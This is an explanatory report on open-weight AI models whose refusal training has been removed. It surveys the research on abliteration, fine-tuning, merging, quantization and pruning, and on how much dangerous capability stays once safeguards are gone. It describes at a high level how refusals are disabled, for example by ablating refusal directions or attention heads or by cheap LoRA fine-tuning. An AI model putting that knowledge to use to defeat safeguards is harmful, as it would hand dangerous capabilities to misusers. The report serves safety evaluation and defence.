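# Open-weight models with their safeguards removed, and the defences that work on self-hosted weights

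## Open weights, self-hosting and where safeguards sit

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download. The weights are the numbers the model learned in training, and they determine what it outputs. Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral AI have published open-weight models. Other developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic for their strongest systems, keep the weights on their own servers and let customers send requests over the internet. An open-weight model is not necessarily open-source. Developers of Chinese open-weight models, for example, mostly keep their training data private, according to F5 Labs researchers quoted in Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*. But someone who has only the weights can still run the model on hardware they control, which is called self-hosting, and can change its behaviour, including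 its refusal of harmful requests.

The publisher trains a model and releases its weights. The operator runs a copy and controls the software around it. A company that offers a model through its own hosted service is usually both. Someone who runs downloaded weights is usually only the operator, and their copy doesn't include any safeguards that ran on the publisher's servers.

### How a model comes to refuse

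A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, appends it and repeats. Pretraining sets the weights for this job. Developers start from random numbers, run a vast amount of text through the model and, after each batch, nudge the weights in the direction that would have made the real next token more likely. Written out, they look for weights $\theta$ that make this sum small:

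$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ of the training text. The formula is the same for a chemistry lesson and for instructions for making a poison, so a model trained on both improves at both.

Pretraining produces a base model, which only continues text. Given a question, it may answer, or it may add more questions in the same style, because the web contains many lists of questions. Further training on a much smaller set of examples turns it into a chat model that takes turns and follows instructions. Developers call all training after pretraining "post-training", and it can change a model a great deal. The Chinese developer Z.ai built GLM-5.3, a leading open-weight model of August 2026, on the same base as GLM-5.2, and noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes the company as saying that "every gain comes from post-training".

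Safety training is the part of post-training that teaches a model to decline harmful requests, commonly through two methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on written examples in which a harmful request meets a refusal. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the chat model is then trained to produce answers that the second model scores highly. *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (Jaiswal, Pratap and colleagues, 2026) states that most open models get some mix of the two, but that the amount varies widely: some developers repeatedly attack their own model and patch what they find, while others do little beyond training it to follow basic instructions.

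Both methods adjust the same weights that pretraining set. The model's tendency to refuse is spread through those weights, not stored in a separate module, and nothing protects it from being changed once the publisher releases them.

### Three test models from 2023

Much of the research on removing and defending refusals used three small chat models from 2023, and they began from very different places.

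Meta released Llama-2-Chat in July 2023 after extensive safety training with supervised examples and RLHF, and the model refused often. Researchers at the Large Model Systems Organization and the University of California, Berkeley, made Vicuna by tuning a Llama model on people's conversations with ChatGPT. Any refusals Vicuna makes come mostly from ChatGPT's answers in those conversations. The French company Mistral AI released Mistral 7B Instruct in September 2023 and reported no specific safety measures for it. Jaiswal and colleagues tested a Mistral 7B model in 2026 and still found little in its documentation about its safety training.

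A high rate of harmful answers from Mistral 7B Instruct is weak evidence that an attack works, because the model refused little to begin with. The same rate from Llama-2-Chat is stronger evidence, because that model refused much more before the attack.

All three models are now outdated. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single capability index, on which the largest Llama 2 model scores 113 and the first Mistral 7B scores 111. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April 2026, scores about 152. Findings about how refusals are represented in the weights may well carry over from the old models to the new ones, but findings about how much harm a model could do with its safeguards removed do not.

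### One harmful request, two routes

Suppose a user asks for a program that will encrypt a hospital's files and display a ransom demand.

On a hosted service, the provider's software receives the message and adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that comes before the user's words and may include rules on what to decline. The provider's input filter, often a small purpose-built classifier, scores the message and can block it before the main model processes it. If the message gets through, the model may still refuse because of its training, and for a request this blunt that will often be enough. It may fail if the user has used a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to comply with a request it was trained to refuse. An output filter therefore checks the draft answer too, and can withhold it.

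The provider also keeps records, so if someone tries forty phrasings of the ransomware request in one evening, it can see them all under one account and close the account. If a phrasing works, staff can study it and adjust a filter or retrain the model, and the fix then covers every user of the service.

Now suppose the operator of a self-hosted copy types in the same request. The weights are stored on a machine the operator owns or rents, and a program the operator chose passes the request to the model.

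| Safeguard | On the hosted service | With the downloaded file |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The provider writes it and users can't delete it | The operator writes one, or leaves it out |
| Input filter | The provider runs it on every message | Absent unless the operator installs one |
| Trained refusal | In the weights | In the weights, which the operator can change |
| Output filter | The provider runs it on every answer | Absent unless the operator installs one |
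| Account monitoring | The provider logs use and can ban users | The publisher sees nothing |
| Later patches | They reach all users of the service | They reach only operators who choose to download a new version |

Of the six safeguards in the table, only refusal training stays with the weights when someone downloads them. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, made the same distinction in July 2026 in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Monitoring, classifiers and bans all need control over access, so a publisher can't apply them universally once the weights are public. Refusal training remains, but people with the weights can often reverse it easily.

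Refusal training, the remaining safeguard, barely hindered AISI's cyber evaluations of recent open models, even with the weights unmodified. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes declined a task, mostly in reverse engineering (working out what a program does from its compiled form), but a few repeat attempts got past that. Cyber tasks are a hard case for refusal training because defenders ask for much the same things as attackers, and a request that names a hospital and a ransom would probably be refused more often. Still, AISI picked these open models as candidates for the most cyber-capable of their time.

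Some operators fill the table's empty rows with their own safeguards. A hospital or bank that self-hosts a model for its staff has good reason to do this, and Microsoft and NVIDIA, in guidance reported by Help Net Security, advise such organisations to use input filtering, output moderation, access restrictions, rate limits and human oversight. The filter may be a guard model, which is a separate model that classifies text as harmful or harmless. This works when the operator and the person making the request are different people, but an operator who makes the requests can switch the filter off.

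A copy of a model from a third party may also lack the refusals that the publisher trained into it, because anyone can modify a model and upload it again. Microsoft and NVIDIA advise operators to check the model's cryptographic signature before testing how it behaves. A valid signature confirms that the file matches the one the publisher released.

### What the publisher gives up

Once a publisher releases a model's weights, it can no longer monitor, patch or recall the copies that others host. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) records that the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched that model on its own service on 23 October 2026 and promised downloadable weights by 4 November. Until Moonshot posted the weights, every request to the model passed through its servers, so it could log or block requests or take the model offline. Afterwards, it could do none of these for self-hosted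 copies.

Without monitoring, the publisher does not learn that a model is being misused. Jaiswal and colleagues add that a user can probe a downloaded model offline for as long as they like and build attacks tailored to it. On a hosted service, failed attacks would give the provider early warning.

A publisher can release an improved version of an open-weight model, as Z.ai did when it followed GLM-5.2 with GLM-5.3 within about two months. But this is a weak form of patching, because the old file still works and the people a safety patch is aimed at are the least likely to install it. Microsoft and NVIDIA warn that even for willing operators, retraining and redistributing weights may lag behind new threats.

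Developers cannot recall a model once its weights are public. CFG's *Beyond the binary*, a European think tank's report on open-weight policy, describes such models as having "no undo button", because anyone can copy and redistribute the weights indefinitely. People also build new models from the copies. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, counts more than 170,000 models built on Alibaba's Qwen family, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026), a Chinese news report. If Alibaba found a serious flaw in a Qwen model, it could delete its own page but could do little about the copies or the models built from them.

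Many operators want to run models that the publisher can't control. AISI lists among the benefits of open weights that no data goes back to the provider and that the provider can't change or retire a model people depend on. The dispute over open release is hard to settle in large part because the publisher's loss of control is also what makes operators independent.

### How far open models trail closed ones

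How much those losses matter depends on what the published models can do. The leading open-weight model changes quickly. *'Better than DeepSeek'* (Franzen, 2026) reported that Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro led in September 2026, with 46 points on the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis. A month later Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55. Willison compared that with 53 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 58 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, both closed, and noted that no model with open weights, or with weights soon to be released, had come so close to the frontier before. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GLM-5.3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 are the other models mentioned most often.

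One index somewhat overstates the strength of Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* reported that Moonshot posted the weights on 5 November and that the model ranked first among open-weight models but thirteenth overall on Agent Arena, which draws on real users' sessions. On ExploitBench, a cyber benchmark, it scored 75, compared with 100 for GPT-6 Astra. Self-hosting this model, the strongest open one, requires owning or renting serious hardware, because its 2.8 trillion weights take up about 5.6 terabytes at two bytes each, far more than a home computer can handle. Mistral 7B takes up about 14 gigabytes at the same precision.

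The best estimate of the average lag across capabilities comes from Epoch AI, which found in May 2026 that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the closed frontier by four months. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch took the top open model and looked for the most recent date on which the best model in existence was not significantly better. This test is lenient, because an open model counts as having caught up if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of the statistical resamplings of the benchmark data. When Epoch required the open model's actual score to be higher, the lag grew to six months.

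Even six months may underestimate the gap. Epoch notes that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions developers can't see and tune for, and that closed laboratories don't always release their most capable models. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks posted on the forum LessWrong, reports a gap of 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones.

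AISI's July 2026 figure for the lag is 4 to 7 months, down from the 6 to 10 it measured through most of 2025, and covers only cyber capabilities. The lower end comes from 70 short tasks in skills such as finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, where GLM-5.2, released in June, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. The upper end comes from simulated networks that a model must attack from start to finish without help. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, on one of these, a 32-step attack that AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI trusts this comparison less because it has fewer networks to test on. It also says the results can't be extended to other capabilities, so they give no lag for biology or chemistry.

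Later evidence suggests that open models still trailed closed ones in cyber capabilities as of the autumn. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, found Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, well below the newest closed models (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page listed a cyber lag of 6 to 7 months, with GLM-5.3 as the leading open model.

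AISI treats the lag between closed and open models as time for defenders to fix their systems, using the best closed models, before similar abilities circulate without the safeguards. It does not claim to know how long the next lag will be. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had recorded, and AISI can't predict from its July results whether open models will repeat them.

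## What a decapitated model is

In machine learning, "decapitated" sometimes describes a network with its output layer, or head, removed. It is not an established term for a model without refusals. A language model's head turns the network's internal numbers into a score for every token that could come next, and developers can remove it to reuse the rest of the network for another job. Thomas (2025), in *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 23*, replaced the head of a small model with one that gives only two scores, for spam and for legitimate messages, and called this "the decapitation technique". *Headless Language Models* (2023) uses a similar metaphor for models trained without an output layer, which can't write text until someone adds one.

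A model that has lost its refusals can still write text, and it answers more requests than before. People who share such models online usually call them "uncensored" or "abliterated". "Abliterated" comes from abliteration, a method that removes refusals by editing the weights directly, without retraining. "Uncensored" can describe a model made by any method. AI developers also use "helpful-only", mostly for research models that they trained to follow instructions but not to decline harmful ones, so these models may never have had refusals to remove.

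These words overlap and cover models with quite different histories. The term from here on is "stripped model", which has a narrower meaning.

### Three conditions

A stripped model meets three conditions:

1. Its developer trained it to refuse harmful requests.
2. Someone deliberately removed or disabled those refusals in the copy itself.
3. The copy kept most of its general ability.

A base model isn't stripped, because nobody has trained it to refuse yet. It is also worse at following instructions. In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) found that the base version of the small model Llama-3.2-1B scored 13.5 points below the chat version on public benchmarks of general knowledge and reasoning, while an abliterated copy of the chat version scored only 1.9 points below it.

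A jailbroken model isn't stripped either, because a jailbreak works through the input and doesn't change the weights. The same copy may well refuse the next user who asks without one. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025), a study of modified models on Hugging Face, makes the same distinction. A change to the weights is permanent and anyone can share the modified file, whereas a jailbreak takes skill to write and a provider may patch it.

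Self-hosting makes the distinction between a jailbroken model and a stripped one slightly less clear, because the operator controls the software as well as the prompt. An operator can force the model's answer to begin with compliant words and then let the model continue. This is still a jailbreak, since it works through text in the model's input. But some methods alter the model's internal signals while it runs, without changing the stored file. If an operator uses one to disable refusals for every request, the running copy counts as stripped.

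Running a chat model without filters doesn't make it a stripped model, because its trained refusals are still in the weights.

### Checking that a model is stripped

In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, 20 models modified to remove their safeguards complied with 80.0% of unsafe requests on average, compared with 19.2% for unmodified models.

But a label such as "abliterated" doesn't guarantee this. In Han and Takahashi's comparison, the abliterated Llama-3.2-1B scored only 1.9 points worse than the chat version on resisting harmful requests, while the base version scored 17.5 points worse. The abliterated copy was also slightly worse at accepting harmless requests, although removing refusals should have made it better. These results suggest that the attempt to strip the model mostly failed. A tester has to compare a copy with the original to tell whether it is stripped.

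The condition about ability needs the same comparison, and it includes the word "most" because removing safeguards can have side effects. In *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, Fafuła (2026) looked for side effects using a task that never triggered refusals. Fafuła had a Google Gemma model, an Alibaba Qwen model and an abliterated copy of each predict whether each of 60 Warsaw-listed stocks would rise or fall in the coming week, for 21,600 decisions in all.

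All four models produced validly formatted answers every time. But the abliterated Gemma bet on a rise 12.2 percentage points more often than the original, and the abliterated Qwen 7.4 points more often. None of the four showed any skill at picking stocks, so the extra optimism didn't come from better judgement. Stated confidence fell slightly in Gemma and rose in Qwen.

Fafuła tested only two pairs, and both abliterated copies came from the same supplier, so the size of the shift may not carry over to other models. But the result is evidence against the common claim that abliteration removes refusals and changes nothing else. Both copies still meet the definition, because it covers abilities, such as following instructions and formatting answers, and optimism about stocks is not an ability.

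### Models with little to strip

Mistral 7B Instruct had light safety training. When Mistral AI released it, it already answered many harmful requests, as a stripped model would, although nobody had removed its safeguards.

Mistral did refuse some harmful requests. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) measured compressed versions of a Mistral 7B model and found that one version's refusal rate on direct harmful requests fell by 16 percentage points, so the uncompressed model must have refused at least 16% of them. A copy edited to remove those refusals would be a stripped model, though the edit would probably change less than the same edit to Llama-2-Chat.

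Vicuna's makers started from the base weights of Meta's original Llama, which had no safety training to remove. So although Vicuna refuses much less than Llama-2-Chat, the released model is not a Llama with its safeguards removed. Someone could strip Vicuna, but that would remove refusals it learned from ChatGPT's answers.

Some "uncensored" models have a history like Vicuna's. A base model trained on conversations with every refusal deleted may answer anything, but it never had safety training to remove. It may be as useful as a stripped model to someone who wants harmful answers. The difference matters to a publisher that releases both a base model and a chat model, because making refusals harder to remove would protect only the chat model.

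### Refusals weakened by accident

Operators often modify models for ordinary reasons and can weaken the refusals by accident. The resulting copy may behave like a stripped model and may be just as dangerous if misused, but it isn't stripped under the definition because nobody set out to remove anything. The distinction is useful for defences because an operator who weakened a model by accident will usually want the refusals back and can test for the loss and repair it, while someone who stripped a model on purpose has no reason to.

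Fine-tuning is the best-known way that models lose their safeguards. In *SafeTune*, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) explain that further training on even harmless medical, legal or coding material can make a model comply with requests it previously refused.

The effect varies a lot between models. Han and Takahashi also audited versions of Llama-3.2-1B that other people had fine-tuned and shared. Compared with Meta's chat version, one fine-tuned for calling software functions scored 5.7 points worse on resisting harmful requests, and one fine-tuned for coding scored 3.1 points worse. A third, Vikhr-Instruct, scored 6.2 points better.

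Refusal rates can also miss part of the damage, because a model can keep refusing most harmful requests and still give more harmful answers to the rest. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) included GPT-4o-mini, a closed OpenAI model that refused more than the open models in the study. After fine-tuning on Dolly, a general set of instructions and answers, GPT-4o-mini produced a violent threat and a sexual insult, which the original model had not done.

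Merging combines the weights of two or more models. In its simplest form it takes a weighted average of two models with the same architecture:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_A + \lambda\,\theta_B$$

Here $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ are the two sets of weights, and $\lambda$ is the share that comes from model B. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) blended the chat versions of Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-2.5-7B with their own base versions in different proportions. Increasing the base model's share weakened the safety behaviour, and scores on a toxicity test fell to about the base model's level. Scores on a test of hazardous knowledge hardly changed, with Qwen's staying between 60% and 62%.

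Such merges could be more useful than the base model to someone with a harmful aim, because they may keep some of the chat model's skill at following instructions, which the base model lacks. This weakens the paper's argument that merges add no new risk because the base model is already public and any merge is at least as safe.

Some merged models are hard to classify. *AlignMerge* (2025) found that carelessly merged models sometimes nominally refuse a harmful request, then describe at length what people typically do in that situation. A test that checks only for refusal wording would count this as safe. Merging can also make a model safer. *SafeMERGE* (2025) merged only selected layers of fine-tuned models, and a Llama-3.1 model fine-tuned for mathematics came out less harmful than the original chat model and slightly better at mathematics than before merging.

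### Compression

The most common form of compression is quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits. A 4-bit copy rounds every weight to one of sixteen values and takes up about a quarter of the original's space, which is why many people who run models on laptops use one.

Kadadekar tested 51 versions of six models, none larger than about 7 billion weights. In ten, the refusal rate fell by 11 to 68 percentage points while answer quality stayed roughly level or improved. The largest drop was in a 4-bit copy of Llama 3.2 1B, whose score on one quality measure rose by 8 points, so an operator who checked only quality would have approved it.

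The compression method made a big difference. Seven of the ten bad cases came from two 4-bit methods, AWQ and GPTQ. Across six models compressed with Q4_K_M, another common 4-bit method, refusal rates never changed by more than 3 points. AI judges scored all the answers. A second AI judge confirmed the ten cases, but no human checked them.

Compression can also make a model refuse more. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) compared three small models with their 4-bit copies, with its main tests registered in advance. Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0% of a set of jailbreak prompts at full precision and 34.8% at 4 bits. The 4-bit copy also refused more harmless requests written in the style of jailbreaks, so it wasn't any better at spotting harm.

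Qwen2.5-3B, by contrast, became more likely to produce harmful content at 4-bit precision. When Kaya forced the first few words of a compliant answer, the full-precision model continued into harmful content 18.0% of the time and the 4-bit copy 24.2%, according to an AI judge. Based on human labels, the increase was larger, at about 19 points, but with an uncertainty range of 6 to 33 points. The third model, Qwen3-4B, showed no significant change.

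Kadadekar and Kaya got opposite results from compressing the same model, Llama 3.2 3B. The refusal rate of Kadadekar's AWQ copy fell by 23 points, while Kaya's 4-bit copy became more cautious. Both results may be right, because they used different compression methods and Kadadekar measured refusals of direct requests, while Kaya used jailbreaks.

Kaya also tested whether any change to the weights would have the same effect. Random changes of the same size as the rounding error moved the models' scores by a few points in either direction and averaged close to zero. Reversing the sign of the real rounding error reversed the estimated effect. The effect therefore depends on the particular pattern of rounding, and an operator can't predict it from the number of bits.

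### Pruning and the three older models

Pruning compresses a model by setting some of its weights to zero. Hasan, Rugina and Wang (2024), in *Pruning for Protection*, tested what this does to refusals in Llama-2-Chat, Vicuna 1.3 and Mistral Instruct v0.2. They used a method called WANDA, which gives every weight an importance score:

$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}| \times \lVert X_j \rVert_2$$

$W_{ij}$ is the weight that connects input $j$ to output $i$, and $\lVert X_j \rVert_2$ measures how strong that input is across a sample of text. A small weight on a weak input gets a low score, and WANDA removes the lowest-scoring weights for each output. The researchers pruned 10%, 20% or 30% of the weights in the attention layers, which relate the tokens of a text to one another, and did not retrain the model afterwards.

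The researchers wrote 225 harmful tasks, 45 in each of five categories: misinformation, cybercrime, hate speech, substance abuse and unlawful behaviour. They inserted each task into ten jailbreak prompts, making 2,250 prompts for each model.

Pruning up to 20% of these weights raised refusals in Llama-2-Chat and Vicuna but had little effect on Mistral. Llama-2-Chat, which already refused the most, had the largest increase, averaging 8.5% across the five categories. Pruning 20% barely reduced its general ability, with its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, falling from 48.3 to 47.5. But at 30% pruning, Llama-2-Chat refused less than the unpruned model.

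Hasan and colleagues suggest that moderate pruning makes a model less distracted by the text of a jailbreak. In Llama-2-Chat, the share of attention that stayed within the harmful request rose with pruning and peaked at 20% pruning, as did refusals. This fits their explanation but doesn't prove it. The link between a model's initial safety training and its gain from pruning is also tentative, because it rests on three models that differ in other ways.

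The size of the benefit also depends on the test. The researchers put harmful requests from the existing AdvBench collection into the same ten jailbreaks. Unpruned Llama-2-Chat already refused 5,699 of the 5,720 resulting prompts, and the version with 20% pruning refused 5,706.

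## Why refusals can be removed while ability remains

Most of the weight changes described above affected a model's refusals much more than its abilities. The leading explanation is that refusals and abilities come from different stages of training. Pretraining stores facts and skills in the weights, including facts about pathogens and how to write malware. Safety training then teaches the model to withhold some of this when a request looks harmful. It can do this without erasing the knowledge, because a refusal gets the same score whether or not the model could have answered.

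If this is right, a stripped model should do about as well as the original on questions about dangerous subjects that neither would refuse. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues at FAR.AI, 2025) found this in Meta's Llama-3 models, using the nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity in the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP). The questions are mostly harmless but cover knowledge that a weapon-maker or hacker would need. Llama-3.1-8B answered 73% of the biology questions correctly, and an abliterated copy answered 74%. But the copy complied with 98% of openly dangerous biology requests, while the original complied with almost none.

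This result shows that the safety training left this kind of knowledge in place. It doesn't show that the copy could write a working plan, because multiple-choice questions only test whether a model can recognise the right answer. Undoing the training can also be cheap. *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training from Llama 2-Chat 70B*, from 2023, reported that one graphics processor and less than $200 were enough for the largest Llama 2 chat model.

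### A small part of the network

The explanation also requires that refusals depend on a part of the network that someone can change without badly damaging the rest. Some of the evidence comes from attention heads. Llama-2-7b-chat has 1,024 of them, 32 in each of its 32 layers. For every token, each head computes how much weight to give the tokens before it and passes on information from them in those proportions.

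In *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) scored each attention head by how much the model's response to a harmful request changed without it. In Llama-2-7b-chat, disabling the highest-scoring head raised the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that the model answered, from 0.04 to 0.64 on average across three collections of requests. This changed 0.006% of the model's weights, or roughly 400,000 out of 7 billion, whereas earlier studies had modified about 5%.

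Zhou and colleagues picked the head separately for each request, so the figure of 0.64 doesn't mean that one head controls every refusal. But disabling the single head that mattered most across a collection of requests raised the rate to 0.72. They report that the heads responsible for refusals have little effect on helpfulness.

In Vicuna-7b-v1.5, disabling one head raised the rate from 0.27 to 0.55. The increase is smaller, as one would expect from a model that refused less to begin with. This version of Vicuna and Llama-2-Chat are both built on Llama 2, and Zhou and colleagues found that models with the same base share some of the heads that matter for safety. Safety training may therefore use features that pretraining already created, such as ones that respond to signs of harm in a request.

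In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also found that refusals were concentrated, though in more heads. They tested two Llama and two Qwen chat models on 50 harmful requests. In Llama-2, a few heads, mostly in the middle and upper layers, ranked among the most important for every request. Llama-3-8B, which also has 1,024 heads, refused a request for help with poisoning someone but answered in detail after the researchers disabled 50 of its heads.

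Disabling too many of these heads also damages the model's abilities. With about 200 disabled, answers became very short or incoherent. The older Qwen model deteriorated sooner. With 150 heads disabled, 36% of its responses to harmful requests were apologies for being unsure what the user meant, compared with none at 50. Huang and colleagues interpret these responses as confusion, but a test that checks only for harmful content would count them as safe.

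Jailbreaks also seem to exploit the concentration of refusal in a few attention heads. When Huang and colleagues rewrote harmful requests as jailbreaks, the eight most important heads in Llama-2 together pushed the model less strongly towards refusal than for the plain requests. Jailbreaks and weight edits may therefore weaken the same mechanism.

Huang and colleagues propose spreading refusals over more attention heads. Their method switches off a random selection of heads at each training step, so the model can't rely on any small group of them to refuse. In their tests, models trained this way kept refusing with more heads disabled and resisted several common jailbreaks better, while remaining about as useful. But someone with the weights can retrain the whole network instead of disabling heads, and that could still remove the refusals easily. Other researchers are therefore working on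 training methods that make refusals harder to remove.

### More than one direction

Other studies look at the signals that pass through the network. As Llama-2-7b-chat processes a token, it keeps a running list of 4,096 numbers, $h$, which each layer reads and adds to. A "direction" is a fixed pattern across those numbers. If $\hat r$ is a direction of length one, then

$$s = \hat r \cdot h$$

measures how strongly the pattern is present at that point.

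In 2024, Arditi and colleagues reported that a single direction in a model's activations controls refusal. Suppressing it stopped models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Abliteration is based on this finding.

Later work suggests that a single direction is too simple an explanation of refusal. *Minionese* (2026), a study of model safety across languages, summarises two of the challenges. Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found families of directions that form a cone with several dimensions, and each direction can control refusal. Zhao and colleagues (2025) found one direction for whether a request is harmful and another for whether to refuse it. A jailbreak can suppress the refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful, which fits the withholding explanation well because the model keeps the information that the refusal was based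 on.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared refusals across 11 sets of requests, including ones that were unsafe, beyond the model's abilities or too vague to answer. Each set had its own direction, although the safety-related directions resembled each other more than they resembled the rest. Yet strengthening or weakening any of these directions had much the same effect, in that refusing more of the right requests also meant refusing more harmless ones. The researchers explain this by saying that all refusals share a core of common features, while features specific to each category shape how the refusal is phrased. Removing a direction also left parts of the refusal mechanism in place.

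So refusal probably isn't a single linear feature, but it has not been hard to remove from the larger models tested so far. Dombrowski and colleagues used a form of abliteration that targets just one direction. It raised compliance with dangerous biology requests to at least 98% in all six of the Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 models they abliterated with 7 billion or more weights. It worked less well on small models. Llama-3.2-1B complied with 67% of the requests after abliteration, and the researchers found no usable direction in the smallest Qwen model. Han and Takahashi tested an abliterated copy of Llama-3.2-1B that had kept nearly all its refusals, which also suggests that abliteration is less reliable on small models.

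### The safety gap

A publisher deciding whether to release a model needs to know what it could do with its safeguards removed, and the original model's refusal rate doesn't measure this. The safety gap is the difference in dangerous capability between a model with and without its safeguards.

The best way to measure it would be to put realistic dangerous requests to both versions and have experts mark the answers. Dombrowski and colleagues knew of no benchmark that does this, and publishing one could itself be dangerous. They estimate dangerous capability from two simpler measurements instead:

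$$D = a \times c$$

Here $a$ is accuracy on the WMDP questions, and $c$ is the share of openly dangerous requests that the model complies with. The safety gap is then

$$G = a_{\text{stripped}}\, c_{\text{stripped}} - a_{\text{original}}\, c_{\text{original}}$$

In an invented example, two models each comply with 5% of dangerous requests before their safeguards are removed and 90% afterwards. The weak model answers 30% of the knowledge questions correctly and the strong model 80%, both before and after the removal.

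$$G_{\text{weak}} = 0.30 \times 0.90 - 0.30 \times 0.05 = 0.255$$

$$G_{\text{strong}} = 0.80 \times 0.90 - 0.80 \times 0.05 = 0.68$$

The two models would score as equally safe on a test of refusals, but the strong model's gap is more than two and a half times as large as the other's.

The formula understates the difference because WMDP questions have four options, and a model that knows nothing still gets about 25% of them right by guessing. A weak model's score in the toolkit comes largely from such guesses. Rescaling accuracy with $(a - 0.25)/0.75$, so that guessing counts as zero, lowers the weak model's accuracy to 0.07 and the strong model's to 0.73. The gaps become about 0.06 and 0.62, so the strong model's gap is now eleven times as large.

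### The gap by model size

Dombrowski and colleagues measured the gap in Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 chat models with between 0.5 billion and 405 billion weights. They tested compliance with 283 requests about biological weapons, 312 about chemical weapons and 516 about cyberattacks, using a model trained to spot harmful answers to classify the responses. They removed the safeguards by fine-tuning the models on a small set of harmful conversations and, separately, by abliteration.

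The table applies the formula to their published biology figures. The gaps come from the unrounded scores.

| Model | Score with safeguards | Score after fine-tuning | Gap after fine-tuning | Gap after abliteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.66 |
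| Llama-3.1-405B | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.65 | no usable copy |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.38 | 0.23 | −0.15 | method failed |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.32 | 0.74 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.16 | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.18 | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.65 |

Dombrowski and colleagues conclude that the gap widens as models get larger. That is broadly true, but Llama-3.3-70B has a smaller gap than the 8B model. This is because it had fewer refusals to remove, not because it was less capable after fine-tuning removed them. It already complied with 18% of the biology requests before the researchers changed anything. Llama-3.1-70B, which isn't in the table, complied with 39%.

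Fine-tuning away the safeguards raised the score of the 72B Qwen model by 0.57 more than that of the 1.5B model. Of this difference, 0.33 came from the larger model's lower score with its safeguards on, and 0.24 from its higher score once they were stripped. Much of the difference therefore reflects better refusals in the larger model. The original 1.5B model complied with 75% of the biology requests, and the original 72B model with only 21%.

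A wide gap therefore doesn't always mean a dangerous model. A publisher could close the gap by releasing a model that never refuses, and nobody would be safer. The stripped model's score is a better guide to how much harm a release could do. The gap is more useful for showing how much a test of the unmodified model would understate that harm. Llama-3.1-405B, for example, scored 0.03 with its safeguards on, hardly more than the 1B model, but 0.68 without them.

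All of these figures are rough. Accuracy and compliance come from different questions, so multiplying them assumes that a model answers dangerous requests as well as harmless ones. If it answers the dangerous ones less well, the score is too high. The study also covers only two families of models, which are now old. Their safeguards were ordinary refusal training, so the results don't show how wide the gap would be in a model built to resist the removal of its safeguards.

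### What stripping costs in ability

How much ability a model loses depends on how someone removes its refusals. In most models, neither method changed accuracy on the multiple-choice test WMDP by much, but that test doesn't measure damage to written answers. Dombrowski and colleagues therefore asked each model 100 harmless trivia questions and had another AI model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, rate the answers.

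Fine-tuning on harmful conversations usually made the answers worse. Llama-3.1-8B's rating fell from 0.93 to 0.70, while the largest model, Llama-3.1-405B, fell only from 0.97 to 0.92. Abliteration did much less damage. The 8B model's rating fell by 0.01, and Llama-3.3-70B's rose by 0.01. The largest drop after abliteration was 0.05, in Qwen2.5-1.5B.

Answering trivia is a narrow test, and abliteration can have side effects that it doesn't detect, such as the optimism about stocks that Fafuła measured. But the results suggest that general ability gives little protection against the removal of safeguards, since an attacker can remove them from a large model and keep nearly all of its abilities.

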